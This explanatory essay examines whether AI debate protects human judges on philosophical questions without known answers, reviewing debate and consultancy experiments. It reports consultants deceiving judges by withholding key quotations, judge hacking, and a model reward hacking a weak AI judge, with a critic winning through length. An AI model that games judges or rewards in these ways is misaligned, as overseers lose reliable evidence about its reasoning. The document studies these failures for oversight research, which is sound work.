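# Does AI debate protect human judges on questions without a known answer?

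## Debate, one-sided advice and questions with no known answer

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and developers use the verdict as a training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to oversee machines whose work they could not judge unaided. Most experiments since then have used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. Philosophical questions rarely have known answers, and for them it is less clear what a judge gains from hearing a second side.

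Suppose a developer asks a woman with no settled view whether it is wrong to create a being whose life will be only barely good. An AI system far better at argument than anyone she has met tells her that it is not wrong, because the being will be glad, on balance, to have lived, nobody else will be worse off, and the being would otherwise never exist. After twenty minutes she agrees. The same system could have argued the opposite, and she might well have agreed with that too. It might have told her that a creator who could make a flourishing life but makes a barely good one has to justify that choice, and that anyone who approves of one barely good life will struggle to object to billions of them in place of a smaller and happier population.

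This matters more because developers train on answers like hers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describe how a similar approach could teach a machine human values by asking people a great many questions and training on their answers. They wanted the answers a person would give if she had her biases pointed out to her, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In practice, the closest a developer can get is probably a considered judgment, meaning the view someone holds after hearing arguments and thinking them over.

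But if the woman reaches whatever conclusion the AI system chose for her, a reward based on her considered judgment carries very little information about the quality of the system's reasoning. It reinforces whatever the system said that persuaded her. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use "judge hacking" for the failure in which a system learns to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

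This is especially a problem in philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects advanced systems to meet many cases that existing human concepts do not clearly cover, and to have to extend those concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He describes how asking people, the obvious remedy, can fail. A capable system may be able to predict that a person will give different answers depending on how it presents the question, and which answer each presentation will produce, so its choice of presentation partly determines the answer.

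### The two protocols

Debate is supposed to help by giving the persuasive system an equally persuasive opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates as follows.

1. The experimenters take a question with two candidate answers and randomly assign one answer to each debater.
2. The judge reads the question and states a credence (a probability) in each answer before hearing any argument.
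3. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
4. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns. The judge can ask questions or say what still needs proof, and gives updated credences, which the debaters see.
5. On each turn the judge either continues for another round, at a small cost, or stops. The credences at that point are the verdict.
6. Each debater earns a score that rises with the judge's final credence in that debater's answer.

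A debater receives log₂(p), where p is the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, so an answer that finishes at 80 per cent scores about −0.32 and its rival, at 20 per cent, about −2.32. The judge receives log₂(p*) − 0.05t, where p* is the final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. At 80 per cent, another round lowers the judge's score by 0.05, about as much as a rise to 83 per cent would add. The difference between the two formulas matters for philosophy because a developer can compute the debaters' reward on any question, since it depends only on what the judge believes at the end, while the judge's score requires ground truth, an answer established independently of the verdict. Nobody has one for the woman's question.

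Debate formats vary. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words and showed human judges the finished transcript. In the original 2018 game by Irving and colleagues, each debater chose an answer, and both could choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered this a strength because no player is required to defend a falsehood. They assigned one player to be honest and one to lie only in experiments, to see whether the honest one would win. Their game was also zero-sum, so one debater's gain was the other's loss.

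The comparison protocol is consultancy, in which the judge hears and questions a single advocate. The woman in the opening example is in a consultancy, even if no one has told her so. Michael and colleagues showed the judge both candidate answers, assigned the consultant one of them at random, and doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round held as much argument as a round of debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. An ordinary assistant may come to tell people what they like to hear, whereas a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant will therefore be right half the time, on average.

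### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters disagree about where someone should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still follow the exchange. If refuting a lie is reliably easier than lying, a debater who misleads will lose to one who points it out, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, something that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

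They also give a mathematical analogy that shows what the judge has to contribute. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to one million, which the judge cannot count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters play perfectly and the judge is a fast algorithm, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, roughly those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A fast judge who only checks one adviser's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

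The whole construction depends on that last step, where the judge sees for herself who is right. With a human in the chair it assumes a good deal:

- She gives up a false belief when someone shows her that it is false. Psychologists have documented the opposite habit, belief bias, in which people grade an argument by whether they already like its conclusion.
- She can follow each step, including steps about things she does not understand.
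- She can reach a sound overall view when the evidence comes in several strands, although a debate tends to run down one of them.
- Her opinion settles. If every new statement still swings her to the other side at the end, the method is not working, and an experimenter can detect this by asking for her opinion along the way.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps biased judges only above some threshold of willingness to correct themselves. A judge who corrects herself once a debater points out her bias will do better with debate than without it, while a judge who welcomes whatever flatters her bias may do worse, because the debater who flatters it best will win. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. Irving and colleagues had already conceded that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs in a picture but doubt it for complex moral questions, and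 they asked whether arguments would move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". They were assuming that some moral sentiments are wrong, which is itself disputed.

### Three kinds of question

In known-answer questions, the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, as when the judge must decide who committed the crime in a detective story. The experimenter can then count correct verdicts. Irving and Askell acknowledged that nobody needs debate for such questions, since a developer with a source of correct answers could train on it directly. They wanted to begin with known-answer questions and work towards questions without known answers.

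Uncheckable questions have a correct answer that nobody involved can look up. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute on errors that human raters share, assumes throughout that the quality of a system's outputs is knowable in theory, even when no one can discern it now. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone concludes about them, think ethics is like this. On their view, there is a fact about whether creating a barely good life is wrong, and the woman may be correct or mistaken about it. Many philosophers would say the same about consciousness, that an octopus either has experiences or does not, even if no test settles which.

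Other questions may have no answer beyond what people would conclude on reflection. Carlsmith thinks ethics is the clearest candidate for these reflection-dependent questions, though he leaves the matter open. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He suggests that there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case, and that people can still care a great deal that it is extended by their own methods of reasoning. He suspects that some questions outside ethics are similar, such as whether some of our concepts still apply once science has changed the picture of the world they came from. He also allows that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection. Irving and Askell likewise expect some disagreements to survive reflection, and they are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans.

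So the woman's question is uncheckable if the realists are right and reflection-dependent if they are not. Either way, no one can grade her verdict as right or wrong. Carro and an earlier group of colleagues had this problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), where they could not compute the judges' accuracy because the debates were on subjective questions. It is also a problem in both cases if her verdict depends on which side the AI system happened to take. A realist will say that the system could as easily have led her away from the truth, and someone who rejects realism will say that it could have led her away from what she would have concluded after hearing the rest of the arguments.

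### Accuracy and steering

People who recommend debate often have two benefits in mind at once. One is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth; when Michael and colleagues report 84 per cent correct under debate against 74 per cent under consultancy, that is accuracy. The other is resistance to steering, which means moving a verdict by choosing who speaks or how, whatever the merits of the position. For a question with answers A and B, the steering effect is

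S = P(judge picks A | A's advocate has the advantage) − P(judge picks A | B's advocate has the advantage).

In consultancy, the advantage is being the only speaker. In a debate both sides speak, so the experimenter must choose another advantage, such as greater skill, the last word or a rhetorical trick, and give it to each side in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with rhetorical tricks in debates about detective stories to separate influence from correctness. The shift they report, Δ, is half the difference between the two conditions, so S = 2Δ.

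Accuracy and steering come from the same two numbers. Write p for the first probability in the definition and q for the second. If A is the right answer and the advantage falls on each side equally often, accuracy is their average, (p + q)/2, and the steering effect is their difference, p − q. Four imagined panels of judges in a consultancy show how the two can part:

| Panel | Picks A, A's advocate speaking | Picks A, B's advocate speaking | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right | S |
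|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes whoever speaks | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Leans towards the speaker | 90% | 60% | 75% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Splits the same way for either speaker | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Chose A beforehand and ignores everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

An experimenter can measure S on the question about the barely good life because the last column, unlike the accuracy columns, does not change with the truth about A and B. The reasoning resembles a test of hiring bias that Irving and Askell discuss, in which economists sent employers otherwise identical résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a callback, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. Similarly, a random choice of which advocate speaks should not decide whether creating the being is judged wrong, even though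 nobody knows the right answer.

S measures how much the outcome depends on whoever arranges the conversation. A high S doesn't mean the judge is foolish, since someone who hears three good reasons for a view and none against it has some reason to move towards it. S also doesn't capture every influence of this kind. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly, with a correct verdict, and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, to shape what the judge learns about some other matter. A debater on the barely good life might draw every example from animals and leave the woman with a new opinion about farming, while her verdict, and therefore S, could stay the same.

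The bottom row of the table shows the more serious problem. A panel that ignores all argument gets a perfect score of zero, and real judges can come close to ignoring all argument. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that judges in a consultancy frequently resisted a consultant who disagreed with their initial beliefs, while agreement often hardened those beliefs whether or not they were correct. Such judges are hard to steer, but it would be just as hard to persuade them with a sound argument against their opinion.

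## Reading-comprehension debates with a hidden text

Much of the evidence that debate helps human judges comes from questions about old science-fiction stories. The questions are from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang and colleagues that uses texts several thousand words long and includes wrong answers meant to mislead anyone who only skims. Because the stories are fiction, a judge who has not read one can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. An experimenter can therefore make one person an expert and another a novice by letting only the first read the story. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap between a very knowledgeable AI system and the person supervising it.

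### Two null results

The first attempts found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid experienced writers to read the stories and write a short argument for a correct or an incorrect answer, backed by one to three excerpts. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts for both answers, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them, and a quarter of the workers distrusted the arguments altogether.

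One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other, so they could not point out misleading arguments for a wrong answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave a smaller, better-qualified group of judges up to five minutes per judgment. After reading both rounds, judges picked the correct answer 72.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20.7 per cent, and otherwise abstained. With only the excerpts, they picked the correct answer 74.8 per cent of the time and the wrong one 17.5 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, judges picked the wrong answer about as often with arguments (13.3 per cent)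 as without (13.7 per cent).

The comparison in these experiments is too narrow to count as evidence against debate in general. Even the judges who saw no arguments saw excerpts that an advocate for each answer had picked out, so they already had much of what an opponent is supposed to supply. The two experiments tested whether adding written arguments to those excerpts helps, and it did not. Neither experiment included judges who heard from only one advocate, so neither measured whether a second advocate protects judges from being misled by the first.

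### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up in several ways at once. Their judges never saw the story, only the passages that debaters chose to quote, which the software highlighted to show they were word for word. Because the judge decided when to stop, a debater could never count on having the last word. Most of the debaters came from New York University's competitive debate team. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) over 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, and Michael and colleagues put the highest accuracy anyone could expect at about 92.5 per cent.

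They suspected that the earlier judges had paid little attention to the arguments because they had learned enough from skimming the story. That seems plausible, but so many things were changed at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered.

Judges in consultancy went wrong mainly when the consultant was defending the wrong answer. Those consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. The judges knew the odds and could ask as many questions as they liked, but this often did not help, because the consultant chose what to quote in reply. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Participants discussed tactics in feedback sessions, and one tip for dishonest consultants was to say there was no evidence for the other side if the judge asked for it.

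Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles. Human judges were right in 78 per cent of the debates and 80 per cent of the consultancies, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 was poor at both jobs. As a debater, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did and hardly engaged with its opponent. As a consultant, it was so bad at lying that an opponent would have had little to add. Judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent correct) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent).

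In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear result with AI debaters by making them more persuasive. On each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments, and a second copy that could not see the story chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per debater per round and 300 for a consultant. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time in debate, 78 per cent in consultancy, and 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

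| Experiment | Advocates | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Human writers | The whole text, for a limited time | 74.8% (excerpts, no arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
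| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The rows used different questions and different judges, so only the comparisons within a row mean much.

Khan and colleagues also looked at what happens as advocates improve, which matters more for future systems than any single score. They ran a tournament between twenty AI debaters and rated each by how often it convinced an AI judge. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the wrong one, so the judge became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge wrong more often. Human judges were also less accurate in debate with two weaker sets of debaters than with the stronger ones. These results are encouraging for the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie,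 at least where a lie has to contradict a text that the opponent has read.

When Khan and colleagues pooled several human verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98. This is another hopeful sign, because pooling could not have raised accuracy that much if most of the mistakes had been systematic errors that judges share.

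### The same question in debate and in consultancy

Michael and colleagues published transcripts in which two judges faced the same question, one in a debate and the other in a consultancy. They picked the example because it shows the contrast well, so it can't be used to estimate how often such contrasts occur. It shows how a quotation can determine a judge's verdict.

The story is "The Cool War", a farce about a Russian spy named Pashkov and his American rival, who have each had surgery to look like the other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the incorrect answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

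In the debate, the judge began at 50 per cent for each answer. The debater with the wrong answer had an excellent quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene in which two Cubans, arrested with a cache of weapons, complain that they have "been framed by a fat little Russian". The judge found this sketchy, moved to 70 per cent for the wrong answer, and asked who the fat little Russian was. The honest debater produced a line in which Pashkov gives his own size as "short and fat". The judge moved to 60 per cent for the correct answer and asked how the framing had worked. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov, who had taken an invoice from the Cubans, drops it into a stolen car, and a later one in which an official reports that the police found it there. After three rounds the judge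 finished at 99 per cent for the correct answer, remarking that the other side had not contested any of this.

In the consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer, and he relied on the same line about a disturbance close to the United States. This judge was suspicious throughout. He asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer, and he asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500. The consultant complied, and even mentioned the arrest of the Cubans, adding that someone on the other side might "spin that quote". But he never quoted their complaint that they had been framed, or the passage where Pashkov plants the invoice. After eleven speeches the judge gave up, noting that "evidence could be being hidden here", and put 60 per cent on the wrong answer.

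The second judge was right about what was happening to him, but this didn't help because he could not ask for a passage he did not know existed. Everything the consultant quoted was genuine, so a rule against fabricated quotations would not have caught the omission. The first judge needed no special skill at spotting deception because someone who had read the story and wanted the consultant's answer to lose found the missing lines.

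### How much of the gain comes from argument

A second advocate adds passages that the first would have left out and an argument about what the passages mean. For philosophy, it matters a great deal which of these helped the judge.

Khan and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of quotations from that of arguments. They ran debates before an AI judge in which the advocates could use only quotations, only arguments, or, as in ordinary debates, both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because they made it easier for the advocate of the wrong answer to mislead the judge. The study found the same pattern in consultancy.

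Nobody has repeated this with human judges and a fully hidden story, but the existing evidence from human judges tends to support the same conclusion. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the excerpts helped judges but the arguments did not. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations. Most wrong verdicts by human judges also came from problems with evidence. In debates, 67 per cent of wrong verdicts occurred because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and in consultancies, 74 per cent occurred because the judge could not extract the key evidence from the consultant.

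But the amount of evidence cannot be the explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed on average 5.8 per cent of the story and human debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet the judges of the debates were more accurate. Debate seems to help because someone with an interest in exposing the advocate chooses part of the evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest another benefit, which depends on argument. If a debater makes a claim and her opponent, who has read the story, does not dispute it, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. This was part of what happened at the end of the debate about Pashkov. The judge also had to be told that the arrest came after the sale and that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, because the quotations would have been hard to interpret without an explanation of how they fitted together.

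When GPT-4 debated the same question, both debaters repeatedly quoted the line about a disturbance close to the United States, and eventually both quoted the report of the planted invoice as well. One presented the invoice as proof that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats, while the other presented it as one more way of making trouble for the Americans. By then neither side was hiding evidence, and the judge had to decide whose reading of it was better.

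The quotations were useful only because the judge could trust them. Khan and colleagues used software to mark the quotations that exactly matched the story, and told judges to trust only those. The researchers say their results are limited to debates with verified evidence of this kind. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could "simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct", and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell which narrative matched it.

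### When the judge can see everything

If an opponent helps mainly by producing hidden evidence, debate should help less when nothing is hidden. On the whole it does.

Khan and colleagues had tried this before settling on the stories. They had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with another copy of GPT-4 as judge, so the judge had the same knowledge as the debaters. On nine of the ten tests, debate gave worse results than having a single model answer the question. Replacing the judge with a weaker model, Claude 2, did not produce a gain either. These failures may be partly due to the debaters. On very hard science questions, they lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case. On other tests, a model assigned a wrong answer often conceded because its developers had trained it to be honest, and debates that end this way are a poor test of what a judge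 gains from hearing a real opponent.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended this work to questions in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation, using weak AI judges and stronger AI debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe that study's gains over consultancy as weak or absent where the judge could see all the relevant information, and investigate when debate helps under those conditions. In their protocol, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. It is a milder form of consultancy than the one in the story experiments, because no model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

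They tried five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Adding the critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score rose by 14 to 16 points out of 100 under the main instructions, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped endorsing wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the successful pairs and failed in the others:

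- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was not enough for the stronger model to be better at solving the problems.
- The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and merely noted that someone disagreed.

A useful objection to a program might be an input on which it gives the wrong result. The judge can work through that input and confirm the failure, much as the judge in the story debate could read that Pashkov had planted the invoice. In both cases, the critic succeeds by pointing to something the judge can check. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs of models is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues say it is only a hypothesis that the same conditions would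 apply to subjects where no program can check the answer. It is hard even to say what the first condition would mean for the question about the barely good life, because finding out whether a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones requires a list of right answers.

### Training a system to win

None of the experiments so far trained the AI debaters on a judge's verdicts. Such training puts much more pressure on the judge, because the system can try millions of arguments and keep whatever works. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters.) Without a critic, the model soon learned to please the judge without solving the problems. Its reward kept rising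 while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver maintained its accuracy through many more training steps. The solver's best accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 without the critic, while a model rewarded directly from the correct answers reached 77.3. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important than the two extra points, since a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

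The critic could also cheat. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining more complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the players in some such way. In mathematics they could see this happening because they had correct answers to compare with the judge's verdicts. A developer training on moral questions would see critics winning more often, and would need some other way to tell whether they had found better objections or a weakness in the judge. The judge in this experiment was also an AI. People may not share its preference for length, but they may well have other weaknesses that an AI system would find.

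### No passage to quote

Michael and colleagues noted that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. Their judges started with almost no opinion (in 91 per cent of the debates, the judge's initial credence was between 45 and 55 per cent), so the experiment could not show what happens when a judge starts with a wrong one. They also recognised that the correct answer in their debates was whatever the question writer had marked as correct. When a question was ambiguous, debaters and judges tried to work out what the writer had meant.

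Nobody wrote the question about the barely good life with an answer in mind, and there is no story that the debaters have read and the woman has not. An AI debater may know facts she doesn't about how such beings would live or what philosophers have written, and its opponent could correct it if it misreported them. If a debater quoted a philosopher accurately, the software would mark the quotation as verified, but this would show only that the philosopher had said it.

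An opponent can still supply something that the first advocate left out. Suppose one debater brings up the billions of barely good lives again. The other can reply that creating one extra being replaces nobody, so the woman can approve of that and still object to giving up a smaller, happier population for the billions. She may not have thought of this distinction, but once she hears it, she can see for herself that it is real. A single advocate arguing against creating the being would have had good reason not to mention it, so the opponent's reply is something like producing the missing passage.

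It helps her less than the passage helped the judge of the spy story, who could stop at 99 per cent because the text described what Pashkov had done with the invoice. She still has to decide whether someone who could create a flourishing life needs a justification for creating a barely good one, and neither debater can show her a line that settles the question.

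## Judges who begin with a wrong opinion on a scientific claim

The judges of the spy story had no view on why Pashkov sold the guns until a debater gave them one. But most people whom a developer might ask about moral questions such as abortion or eating meat made up their minds years ago, unlike the woman with no settled view on barely good lives. If they are mistaken, the debater arguing for the correct answer has to change their minds, while the opponent can win by agreeing with them. Two research groups have tested debate on judges whose opinions they recorded first, using scientific claims so that they could tell which opinions were wrong.

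### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

The experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong opinions. To find judges for the COVID-19 claims, the researchers surveyed 650 people living in the United States about where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They picked 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

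The claims were narrower than the survey questions. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Each judge called a claim true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, and judged the claim again after three rounds with the AI advisers. All the advisers were GPT-4o. The debaters gave opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, while in consultancy the judge replied after each round. The advisers could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, some accurate and some containing misinformation.

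Debate beat consultancy by between 4 and 10 percentage points across the two subjects. It also left the COVID-19 judges with a better sense of how much they knew, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Before hearing any argument, judges in both conditions scored about 0.27, slightly worse than that baseline. Debate improved the score to 0.231 and consultancy worsened it to 0.335, with the most confident judges badly overconfident.

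On COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate led to an improvement of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate is supposed to correct wrong opinions, but here it seems to have helped most the people who already had the right ones. If that were generally true, debate would widen the gap between the two groups.

But the researchers measured these gains against consultancy, and mainstream judges gained more because they did worse under consultancy. With a single adviser, their odds of reaching the right verdict were only 0.70 times the sceptics' odds. With two advisers, the groups were about equally accurate (an odds ratio of 1.10). One possible explanation is that people who trust scientific authorities are also readier to trust an AI system that cites web pages, even when its assigned verdict is false. The difference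 in gains could also be due to chance, since the test of whether the protocol mattered more for one group than the other gave p = 0.13.

A more serious problem with the overall comparison is how the debate judges were selected. The researchers chose 51 people who had already taken part in the consultancies, picking them for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. These judges were therefore more careful than the full consultancy group, and they had practised. The two groups' starting Brier scores were nearly identical, which suggests the debate judges didn't know more about the claims, but careful people probably get more out of an argument. Some of debate's advantage may be due to this selection, and it is hard to say how much.

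### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each participant only one debate or consultancy. They wanted subjects that ordinary people would have some opinion about but know little about, and chose ten, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each subject they wrote one true and one false general statement, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements. People who believed the false general statement would tend to believe the false statement in each pair too.

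A participant might say that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. She would then choose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, while in the false one it paid for exploratory research into such flights and later concluded that the idea was not viable. She would state her confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again.

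In that debate, the debater defending the true account pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other debater said that you "cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The judge had no verified quotations, so she had to work out which debater was making things up, which anyone with a vague memory of Concorde could do.

The official answers can be disputed. The same advocate dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde opened the market that the ban supposedly constrained, and a careful judge might have counted that against the advocate. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked the pairs they wrote.

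### Does debate beat consultancy here?

Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. The improvement remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, improves accuracy.

Both results compare a group with its own starting point, and the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The experiment split its 507 participants across five conditions, and 53 of the 92 people in this debate group and 39 of the 80 in consultancy gave correct final verdicts. A gap of nine percentage points between groups this small could easily be due to chance. A standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.24, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 6 points in consultancy's favour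 to 24 in debate's.

The groups also began ten points apart, with the debate group below chance. A group that starts unusually low has more room to rise, so a sceptic could argue that the debate group only rose to the level where it should have started. Part of the starting gap may come from the makeup of the groups, since 60 per cent of the consultancy judges held the true general belief, compared with 51 per cent of the debate judges.

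Counting the people who changed their minds takes care of most of this worry:

| Condition | Correct at the start | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 53 of 92 |
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 39 of 80 |

Debate judges were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong initial answer as a right one. If the debates had told them nothing useful, the two rates would have been equal, however many judges had begun with each kind of answer. Consultancy judges changed their minds more often than debate judges, but they abandoned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, as one would expect if many of them followed whichever answer the consultant was defending. Confirming this would take a breakdown of the verdicts by the consultant's side,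 which the steering effect S also requires.

Two further groups read debates of the same kind and gave verdicts before going on to a discussion, which allows a check on the first group's verdicts. In the group of 127 people, judges changed 11 per cent of their right answers and 34 per cent of their wrong ones, almost exactly as in the table, and accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent. In the group of 105, judges changed 26 per cent of their right answers and 35 per cent of their wrong ones, and accuracy rose only from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Across the three groups, 190 of 324 judges had the correct answer after the debate. Random guessing would do that well about once in a thousand attempts.

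These debates probably informed their judges. Whether they did better than consultancy is still uncertain, because the consultancy result depends on 80 people. Debate looks better if the groups are compared by how much they improved instead of where they finished (p is about 0.03 for the debate group of 92), but p rises to about 0.1 when the other two debate groups are included. The conditions also differed in format and pay. Consultancy judges questioned the consultant in a chat, whereas debate judges read a finished transcript. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for the debate group in the table and £11.48 for consultancy. The debate group that improved least was also the worst paid, at £10.40, which may be a coincidence.

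### Who changed their minds

Among the 92 debate judges, those who held the false general belief improved more than those who held the true one. Of the 45 with the false belief, 9 chose the correct narrower statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards. Of the 47 with the true belief, the number rose from 29 to 33. Neither change is significant on its own after correction.

This result seems to contradict the COVID-19 result, in which judges nearer the truth gained more, because the two experiments define a gain differently. The COVID-19 researchers subtracted accuracy in consultancy from accuracy in debate. The same subtraction for Carro and colleagues' judges gives a gain of 12 points for those who held the true belief and 10 for those who held the false one. Neither experiment provides much evidence that debate works only for people who are already mostly right.

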